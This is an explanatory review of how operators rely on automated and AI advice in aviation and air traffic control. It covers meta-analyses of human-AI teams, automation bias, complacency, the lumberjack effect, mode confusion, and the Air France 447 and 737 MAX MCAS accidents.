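Traffic managers can reject anything SMART recommends, and a controller can overrule a heading that a program proposes. This authority is useful only if they overrule the recommendations that are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure whether people do this, distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Operators rely on a system appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and accept or reject it accordingly.

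Recent data suggest that ignoring good advice may be a more common mistake than over-reliance. Over-reliance gets more attention, probably because it shows up in accident reports. When an operator ignores good advice and no harm follows, usually nobody notices.

### Working with AI compared with working alone

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

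*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already found this pattern in 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as with an advisory system.

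Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of combining a person with an AI depended most on which was better alone. The combination usually beat both when the person was better, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. In one study, which tested both situations, the AI was 73% accurate. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with help, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

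*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that the losses were shrinking. The 2026 result makes that less likely because it shows a loss at least as large in an almost entirely different set of studies.

The two analyses also differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explaining the AI's advice made no measurable difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations and dividing the task between the person and the AI were each associated with larger gains over people working alone. Dividing the task was also associated with better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone. These findings are exploratory, because experiments that included explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. AI agents also extracted the data, and people checked only a small part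 of their work.

Few of these experiments put trained operators under a time limit, so the averages cannot predict how a controller would perform. But the results raise a problem for human oversight, because as advisory systems become better than the people they advise, more operators will face situations where giving a person the final say has tended to reduce accuracy.

### Good advice that people ignore

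*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied how this loss comes about by reanalysing ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Some were specialists looking for skin cancer or growths in the colon, and others were members of the public looking for fake videos or false headlines. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and people's own judgments differed from its advice in about a third.

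People mostly kept their first answer when the AI disagreed with them. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. Right advice contradicted the person in 21% of all cases, and wrong advice contradicted a correct judgment in 13%. In every 100 cases, people lost about 14 right answers by ignoring the AI and about 3 by following it.

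These rates also show that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong. They correspond to a sensitivity of only about 0.4 on the *d′* scale used for alerting systems, where zero means guessing. The figures leave out cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake. In those cases, being more willing to disagree would not help, because the person already agrees with the advice.

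### When checking improves on the machine

Suppose a system's advice is right 95% of the time. An operator accepts 98% of the right advice and corrects 40% of the wrong advice, and every rejection of right advice leads to an error. Of 10,000 recommendations, 9,500 are right, and the operator rejects 190 of them. The other 500 are wrong, and the operator corrects 200. The operator and system together are right 9,510 times, or 95.1%. That is ten more right answers than the system would give alone, and 300 wrong recommendations still go uncorrected.

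With an error rate of 5%, the condition for improving on the machine, *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*, becomes 0.05 × *c* > 0.95 × *w*, or

*c* > 19 × *w*

where *c* is again the share of wrong advice that the operator corrects and *w* the share of right advice that the operator rejects. The 19 is the number of right recommendations for each wrong one. An operator who rejects 2% of right advice has to correct more than 38% of wrong advice to add any accuracy, and the operator in the example only just does. The requirement rises quickly as the system improves.

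| How often the advice is right | Right recommendations for each wrong one | Wrong advice an operator must correct to break even after rejecting 2% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8% |
| 90% | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 19 | 38% |
| 98% | 49 | 98% |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible |

In the last row, the operator makes the result worse despite catching every error. The same calculation roughly fits the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets. The AI was right 77% of the time, so it gave 3.3 right recommendations for each wrong one. People rejected about 18% of the right advice and corrected about 45% of the wrong advice, but they needed to correct about 60% to match the AI's accuracy. By these averages, a person with AI advice was right about 74% of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

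Accuracy is a poor target when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. If following wrong advice does *K* times as much harm as rejecting right advice, checking reduces total harm when

*c* > 19 × *w* / *K*

When *K* is 100, an operator who rejects 2% of right advice needs to correct only about 0.4% of wrong advice. An example is a traffic manager who turns down some good shortcuts to stop one reroute into a thunderstorm.

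For a resolution advisory, the balance of harm is reversed. A needless climb does little harm, but a pilot who rejects a correct instruction may collide with another aircraft. If rejecting right advice does ten times as much harm as following wrong advice, the 19 becomes 190. A pilot who could correct 40% of wrong advice would then do more harm than good if they also rejected more than about 1 in 475 correct instructions. This is a good argument for requiring pilots to obey these advisories at once, and against applying the same rule to every kind of advice.

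The calculation assumes that rejecting correct advice always leads to an error. This overstates the harm in much of air traffic control, where several headings may resolve the same conflict and a rejection may add only a few seconds' delay. The calculation also overstates the benefit of rejecting wrong advice, because *c* counts corrections, and an operator who notices that advice is wrong still has to find something better before the time budget runs out.

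Operators also can't adjust *c* and *w* separately just by deciding to. An operator who becomes more sceptical will usually reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice, much as moving an alert threshold exchanges one kind of error for another. To improve both, the operator has to get better at telling right advice from wrong, which requires information about when the system fails.

### What builds and breaks trust

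The usual account of what makes operators more or less willing to accept advice comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The review distinguishes trust from reliance, which is what the person does. A controller may trust a tool but have no time to set it up, or distrust it and use it anyway because the sector is too busy.

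According to Lee and See, people base their trust on information about a system's performance, process and purpose. Performance is how well the system has done so far. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for, and whether the operator is using it for that. New operators may have to start with purpose, because they have read the manual but have not yet seen the system work. A pilot who gets one resolution advisory every ten years learns little about the system from experience, so their trust has to come mostly from training and from what colleagues say.

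Colleagues can strongly influence whether operators follow advice. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after several false alarms, but in one experiment cited by Lee and See, gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this slowing.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Operators who trust a system beyond its capability use it where they should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that the automatic navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before running aground. When operators trust a system too little, they lose its benefits, as paper mill workers did when they rejected automatic controllers.

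Operators' trust needs to match a system's reliability in each situation, not only on average. If a system is right 99% of the time in cruise and 80% of the time in storms, an operator who trusts it at a steady 95% will check too much in cruise and too little in storms. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for the ability to vary trust with the function and the moment, and the UK controllers' trust contours are an example.

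Faults reduce trust, but the effect spreads over time. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, trust moved towards a new level along an exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly:

*T*(*t*) = *T*new + (*T*old − *T*new) × e^(−*t*/*k*)

Here *t* is the time since the change, and the constant *k* describes how slowly trust adapts. If *k* were 20 recommendations, about 37% of the gap would remain after 20 recommendations and 5% after 60. Lee and See report that a model of this kind accounted for 60–86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. An operator whose trust adapts slowly will keep accepting advice for some time after a system gets worse, and keep rejecting it for some time after engineers repair the system.

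A fault's predictability affects operators' trust as much as its size does. A small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one, because operators could learn to work around the constant error. They could even regain trust in the faulty system. This may be why the UK controllers tolerated tools they knew to be imperfect. It also suggests that operators could trust a machine-learning system with fewer but less predictable errors less than the tool it replaces.

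Early experience also has a lasting effect. People who first used a system when it was unreliable still trusted it less after it improved. They also used it less, so they had fewer chances to see the improvement. This problem is worst for automation that takes control, because operators can't see how it performs while it is switched off. Operators who ignore an advisory system can still check what it recommends and whether it would have been right.

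Even attentive operators are slow to learn how reliable a system is when it is usually right. A system that is right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of making 50 correct recommendations in a row, and an operator who sees such a run may conclude that the system is almost perfect. Operators also often do not find out whether a recommendation was right, especially after rejecting it.

Self-confidence affects the decision as much as trust. Operators in the simulated plant tended to take manual control when they trusted themselves more than the automation. In a test of a car navigation aid, mistakes reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a city they knew. Some of this confidence is misplaced. In one experiment reviewed by Lee and See, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was based on their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well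 as they did.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Experiments on automation bias show that people can follow a system they do not particularly trust. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots who regularly flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. They distinguished omission errors, in which the pilot misses a problem because the automation did not report it, from commission errors, in which the pilot follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

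In a simulator study, pilots missed a little over half of the automation failures that came without a message. When a false message reported an engine fire, the pilots who received it shut the engine down, even though the other engine instruments looked normal. Several later remembered other signs of fire that had not been present. Shutting down the engine was understandable, because a fire message gives a pilot good reason to act fast, but the false memories suggest that some pilots had not checked the other instruments and did not realize they had skipped this check.

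This experiment had no group flying without the automation, so it could not show how many problems the pilots would have missed without it. A report for NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students that included such a group. The students used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

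Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The aid still improved the overall result. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more right than the unaided students on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. An organisation that looks only at the total would consider the aid a success. That may be reasonable if all errors are equally serious, but it may be disastrous if the missed events are the dangerous ones.

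Too much trust does not fully explain these errors, because the students underrated the aid. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, and they still followed it over gauges they knew were perfect. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the tasks tended to make more errors. Reading an instruction also takes less effort than reading a gauge, especially for someone busy with a joystick, and that may matter more than any belief about which is more accurate.

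Skitka's follow-up study found no significant difference in errors between 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The co-pilots had to watch for events while doing multiplication problems, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed about 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. A related NASA simulation also found automation bias in crews of two professional pilots, although it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

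Berger and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions would have been if a person and the AI had judged each case separately and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, had settled any disagreement. This arrangement would have been about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average than giving one person the AI's advice. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received the advice directly had accepted it.

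This works only if the two people judge independently. Skitka's co-pilots shared a screen with the pilot and saw the same instructions, so the aid could mislead both at once. However, when the AI was wrong, the independent second person rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who got the advice directly. The method gains accuracy because the AI is usually right, and it would be a poor safeguard against a rare but disastrous error. It also needed a second person in 22–49% of cases. Traffic managers planning hours ahead might have time for that, but a crew with 35 seconds would not.

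### Complacency and divided attention

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed complacency to how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to the one that automation seems to be handling and more to the manual ones. They argued that automation bias has much the same cause. An operator who is short of attention may not look at a gauge, or may look at it without taking in the reading.

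Experiments support the claim that competing tasks make people worse at monitoring automation. Lee and See describe a study in which participants detected almost all of the automation's failures when monitoring it was their only job, but missed many more when they also had to do other tasks by hand. Researchers found the same pattern when failures were much rarer, and also with highly experienced pilots, so experience with aircraft does not seem to protect people from it.

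Personality is a poor predictor of who will miss automation failures. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about tendency towards complacency detected 53% of failures, while people who scored low detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. If so, choosing suspicious people to supervise automation could be a mistake.

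Calling an operator complacent also implies that they should have checked more, which a missed failure does not prove. The human factors researcher Neville Moray argued that operators may be monitoring about as often as they should, given how rarely the system fails and the time and attention each check takes. A controller who stops checking a reliable tool to watch two aircraft in a storm may be making the right choice, even if the tool fails at that moment. To show that someone was complacent, investigators would need to establish how often a sensible person would have checked, and few studies do.

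Checking less often delays the operator's response when a system fails to give an alert, because the operator finds the problem only at the next check. A controller who looks at a pair of aircraft once a minute will notice an unreported conflict after 30 seconds on average. If the controller looks every three minutes because the alert has always worked, the delay averages 90 seconds and can reach nearly three minutes. That can use up all the time available to resolve the conflict before anyone begins to think about a solution.

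Complacency can reinforce itself, because an operator who checks less sees fewer faults, trusts the system more, and then checks even less. Giving the task back to the operator may interrupt this cycle. In one simulation, participants who took over monitoring the engine instruments for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting automation failures afterwards.

### Time pressure and who decides first

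*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect of time pressure on people using AI in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. It scored how far people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average for the 28 people compared was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. If someone's own estimate was 40 and the AI's was 60, time pressure would move their final answer from 49.6 to 50.8. The effect was statistically significant but small. People with more clinical experience or more confidence in their own judgment gave the AI less weight.

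*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who took longer over a decision resisted wrong advice better but also rejected more right advice. They relied on the AI less, with no clear sign that they were better at telling good advice from bad. Disagreement may also have slowed their decisions, since people probably think longer when advice contradicts them. Higher stakes did not make people more careful with wrong advice and, if anything, led them to follow it more.

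The effect of time pressure may depend on whether operators see the advice before or after making their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes three earlier experiments. Two of them suggest that people in a hurry stay close to whatever came first, which psychologists call anchoring. People who saw the advice first tended to keep to it, while those who had already decided tended to keep to their decision, though they were more likely to switch to the AI's answer if they had more time. In the third experiment, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the advice first, and were about as accurate.

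These findings partly conflict. Time pressure moved people towards the AI's advice in pathology, but in one of the other experiments it made them stick with their own first decision. How firmly someone has decided before the advice arrives may matter more than the time limit.

Asking operators to decide before seeing the advice makes them look at the evidence and gives them something to compare with the advice. But it takes time, and it may also make them reject more good advice. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with correct advice ignored it two-thirds of the time. A controller who was already planning a solution when the advice appeared has decided first without needing extra time. A pilot who learns of a threat from the resolution advisory itself has no earlier decision to compare it with, and no time to make one.

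### Confidence displays, explanations and prompts to think

A system can also display a confidence level for each recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues found no measurable benefit from confidence displays in their 2024 analysis, even though these should help operators more than an overall reliability figure by letting them see which advice to check. People in the signal detection experiments also made inefficient use of an aid's confidence levels.

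In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a neural network that advised pilots on how to handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, and the other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots with the updated information had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. They could see the aircraft respond and had time to change their minds, which may explain why the display helped more than similar displays in experiments where each answer was final.

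The usefulness of a confidence display also depends on how accurate its confidence values are. If the system gives 95% confidence to recommendations that are right 80% of the time, an operator who relies on the display will check too little. Learned systems can assign high confidence to wrong recommendations in situations that were missing from their training data, which is where operators most need a warning.

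Explanations have a mixed record outside air traffic control too. Berger and colleagues examined 16 versions of advice with explanations, such as highlighted words or similar cases, and found that the explanations did not consistently help people tell right advice from wrong. Dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. The 2026 meta-analysis linked explanations to better performance, but it compared people using AI with people working alone, so the gain could come from accepting more good advice rather than catching more errors.

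The type of explanation may account for some of the difference. Operators can catch a mistake more easily from a reason they can check against the actual situation, such as "aircraft B is due to descend in two minutes", than from a coloured map of what influenced the model. Both kinds take time. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read, longer than a controller and pilot need on average to exchange an instruction.

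Designers can also try to make people think before they accept advice. In the second experiment, Skitka tried the simplest method, adding the word "Verify" to every automated instruction for half of the students, but they followed as many wrong instructions as the others. Because the prompt appeared every time, it didn't show which instructions were wrong, and students could press the button without checking the instruction.

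In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. People had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but people liked them less. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who do not.

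Such designs are easiest to justify when wrong advice is much more harmful than delay. A traffic manager reviewing a reroute two hours ahead can wait ten seconds for the recommendation. Near the ground, where a resolution advisory may come only 15 seconds before closest approach, the same wait would leave the pilot five seconds to respond.

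## Losing track of the system, surprise and late takeover

Operators can judge advice well only if they know what is going on. Keeping track is hard when a machine does the routine work and a person has to take over if something goes wrong. The time budget starts when the problem starts, and an operator who was busy with something else has to use part of it to find out what the aircraft or plant is doing.

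### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, including spotting rare faults, diagnosing them and taking control by hand. Automation also takes away the everyday work that kept operators in practice. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

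Operators who take over from automation also know less about the current situation. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have made from the readings, and these take time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over an automated plant at once can't prepare this way.

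Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A controller may, for example, see that an aircraft is at 31,000 feet without realising that it is still climbing towards another one.

Operators who monitor automation lose situation awareness partly because they become complacent, and partly because watching a machine choose an action does not make them think about the situation as choosing it themselves would. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. In 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 compensated for an engine that had lost power. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered.

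Bainbridge points out that when a company installs a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person and take more into account, the person supervising it cannot check each decision in real time. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Her article contains few measurements, and some of its claims are too strong. She wrote that nobody can keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, but a controller with a dozen aircraft has much more to look at. Later research supports the general concern. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better situation awareness tended to perform better, though the link was moderate and skill could partly explain both.

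People may not notice that they have lost track of the system. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a study in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving themselves. If control-room operators are similar, asking them whether they are ready to take over is a poor safeguard.

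### Does more automation make recovery harder?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage, such as analysing information, or if it also covered later stages, such as choosing an action. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by how well people did with them. They calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings match perfectly, −1 if they are exactly opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

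| What the experiments measured | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | −0.24 |

More automation helped with routine work but made recovery worse. The reduction in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Researchers call the trade-off between routine performance and recovery the lumberjack effect. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares automation to a tree, which does more damage when it falls if it is taller.

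The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. In experiments that compared systems that analyse with systems that choose, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. This is a reason for caution about systems that recommend a single solution. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, both by the same Berlin research group. The method also ignores effect size, so a one-second delay can count as much as a thirty-second one.

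Suppose automation fails in a share *q* of cases. If *G* is the gain from extra automation when it works and *L* is the loss when it fails, it helps on average when

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

A tool that saves a controller 2 seconds when it works and delays the controller by 60 seconds when it fails would save time overall if it failed in less than about 3% of cases. But the savings are spread over many ordinary cases, while each 60-second delay falls within a single conflict and could use up half of a two-minute warning.

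*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Eight crews carried out procedures with different degrees of computer support and had to deal with a faulty valve. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after the failure did not appear.

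Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), replied that the valve had failed while the computer support kept working, so the study did not test what happens when the support itself fails. Better support could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.

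The small number of crews is another weakness. With eight crews, each tested in every condition, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if that difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. It could miss a smaller difference that might still matter in an emergency.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They had based their earlier doubts about such models partly on the view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Their later paper, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), returned to the dispute and argued that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others. In real accidents, the automation often works as its designers intended but receives bad data. Near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish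 Airlines Boeing 737 gave a height below zero while the plane was still almost 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, cut it to idle as if the plane were landing, and the plane crashed.

Both sides could be right about different failures. More automation leaves the crew more time to think when part of the plant breaks and the support system keeps working, but if the support system itself fails, the crew that relied on it most has the most to work out. The task probably matters too, because the nuclear crews worked through a procedure step by step with few distractions, while a controller has other aircraft to watch.

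Researchers could test this explanation by giving professional crews both kinds of failure in realistic, busy scenarios and measuring what the crews know at the time. Each crew should meet the support system's failure only once. The nuclear crews had a valve fault in all four of their scenarios, so the later faults can hardly have surprised them. An earlier experiment with 20 air traffic controllers gives inconclusive evidence for the trade-off. The controllers did better with a conflict-detection aid than without it when the aid was reliable, and worse when it was not, but the second difference could have been due to chance.

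### Automation surprise and mode confusion

Automation can also confuse operators when nothing has failed. Most cockpit automation has several modes, which determine what it does with the pilot's inputs. An Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate.

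Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this kind of confusion among airline pilots in the 1990s. They collected pilots' accounts of times the automation had surprised them, then had 20 experienced pilots fly simulator tasks that tested their understanding of it. Most of the pilots' difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or from gaps in their knowledge of how the modes worked together. These gaps mattered most in unusual situations when pilots had little time.

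Some mode changes happen without any action by the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude. Often the only sign is a change in a small label on the display. In later work on the more automated A320, Sarter and Woods still found mode errors and automation surprises. They also found more opportunities for pilots to step in too late, or not at all, when the automation did something they did not want.

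Eye tracking has since shown why pilots miss these changes. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and found that they looked at speed, height and other basic readings much more than at the mode labels. The pilots often failed to notice automatic mode changes, and sometimes looked at a label without working out what it meant for the flight. The researchers chose difficult situations, so these studies explain how mode confusion happens but not how common it is on ordinary flights.

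*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should focus on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, whether or not the automation has failed. This seems right for mode confusion, since a more reliable autopilot would be no easier to follow if its display stayed the same.

### How startle and surprise use up time

Startle is a brief reflex set off by something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between events and expectations. An alarm can startle a pilot who was expecting it, and an engine that quietly stays at idle can surprise a pilot without startling them.

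The reflex lasts about a second. In laboratory studies, it disrupted simple movements for a few seconds and more demanding thinking for up to about half a minute. Surprise lasts until the operator finds an explanation that fits what is happening, which can take much longer. The table uses invented times, in seconds, to show how each might affect the response to a fault that leaves 35 seconds to act.

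| Step | Expected fault | Startle | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Understanding | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Deciding | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Acting | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Waiting for a response | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 21 | 27 | 42 |

In this example, a startled pilot still has time to spare but a surprised one does not. Surprise delays noticing the problem because people look where they expect to find problems. It delays understanding most, because the pilot first has to give up an explanation that no longer fits. Startle mainly slows each step a little, but it can also cause a hasty action that the pilot then has to undo.

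In a 2017 simulator experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, unexpected stalls made it harder for airline pilots to follow the recovery procedure they had learned. Airlines now include surprise in some of their training for this reason.

### Air France 447: advice that may have misled

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

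The aircraft's flight director is an advisory system. Its bars on the pilot's display show whether to raise or lower the nose and which way to bank, and the pilot decides whether to follow them. The French investigators found that the bars disappeared and came back several times after the speed readings failed. At times they showed a nose-up command while the stall warning was sounding, although the pilot needed to lower the nose to recover.

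The investigators could not establish whether the pilot followed the flight director bars. They concluded that the bars may have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate. The procedure for unreliable airspeed required the crew to switch the flight director off, but they did not.

The stall warning was misleading too. It stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated its input data as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) cites the French finding that the series of failure messages did not allow the crew to diagnose the problem quickly.

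The flight director was only one of several factors, but it is a clear example of a system that kept giving advice after it had lost the information it needed. The investigators recommended changing it so that the bars either disappear or give appropriate guidance when the stall warning sounds. Bainbridge made a similar point in 1983 when she wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second assumption

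The faulty system on the Boeing 737 MAX, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), controlled part of the tail directly instead of advising the pilots. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, or cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The system's safety therefore depended on how quickly pilots recognised a fault and used these controls.

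A false reading from one sensor activated MCAS on two flights that crashed. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157.

Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, a part of the tail, and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately use the trim switches to relieve any heavy force on the control column. If the movement continued, they would recognise it as a runaway stabiliser and carry out the procedure for that failure from memory. On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

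ThePrint reports that pilots were supposed to recognise the failure within one second and react within three more. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, this four-second assumption followed accepted FAA standards. But Boeing had evidence that four seconds was too short. CBS News reports that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault, and found the result "catastrophic".

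The Lion Air pilots were also slower than Boeing had assumed. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* gives a response time of about eight seconds for both the crew that crashed and the crew that had the same fault on the previous flight. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, considered the delay understandable. The pilots first felt a force on the control column and pulled against it before using the trim switches.

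MCAS could move the tail for about 10 seconds at a time, so a few seconds' delay in interrupting it made a large difference. If it moved at a steady rate, a pilot who interrupted it after four seconds had 40% of the full movement to undo, while one who took eight seconds had 80%. MCAS could then start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes.

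The false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault behind it, so the pilots did not have to deal with these alerts. Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

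The crew of the previous Lion Air flight did stop MCAS, but it took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds. They had that long because they kept countering the nose-down movements. They then flew on and landed safely.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that explained how a false sensor reading could affect the aircraft and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency assumed 99 out of 100 crews would then respond correctly within 10 seconds. The agency also projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if Boeing did not correct MCAS.

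The Ethiopian Airlines crew appear to have cut power to the trim motor after the second unwanted movement. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the forces on the tail made this hard to correct with the manual wheel. The crew apparently restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had identified the right remedy, but too late for it to work as intended.

In 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, though it cannot enforce them. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked for better ways to test such assumptions, and for cockpit tools that help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alerts go off.

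In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress directed the FAA to ensure that safety assessments use realistic pilot response times. Congress also required manufacturers to disclose more about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and set a deadline for new airliner designs to have modern crew alerting. It later changed the alerting requirement for the remaining 737 MAX models in exchange for other safety improvements.

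Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree too much. It activates only once per event, and pilots can counter it with the column alone. Giving a slow or confused crew much more time in this way is probably more dependable than expecting every crew to respond within four seconds.

### Keeping operators informed

Making automation's changes harder to miss can help operators keep track of it. In a 1999 simulator study, Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter compared visual mode labels with vibrations on the skin. Pilots detected more unexpected mode changes with the vibrations, and responded faster, even when busy with visual tasks. They still have to understand the change after a vibration alerts them to it.

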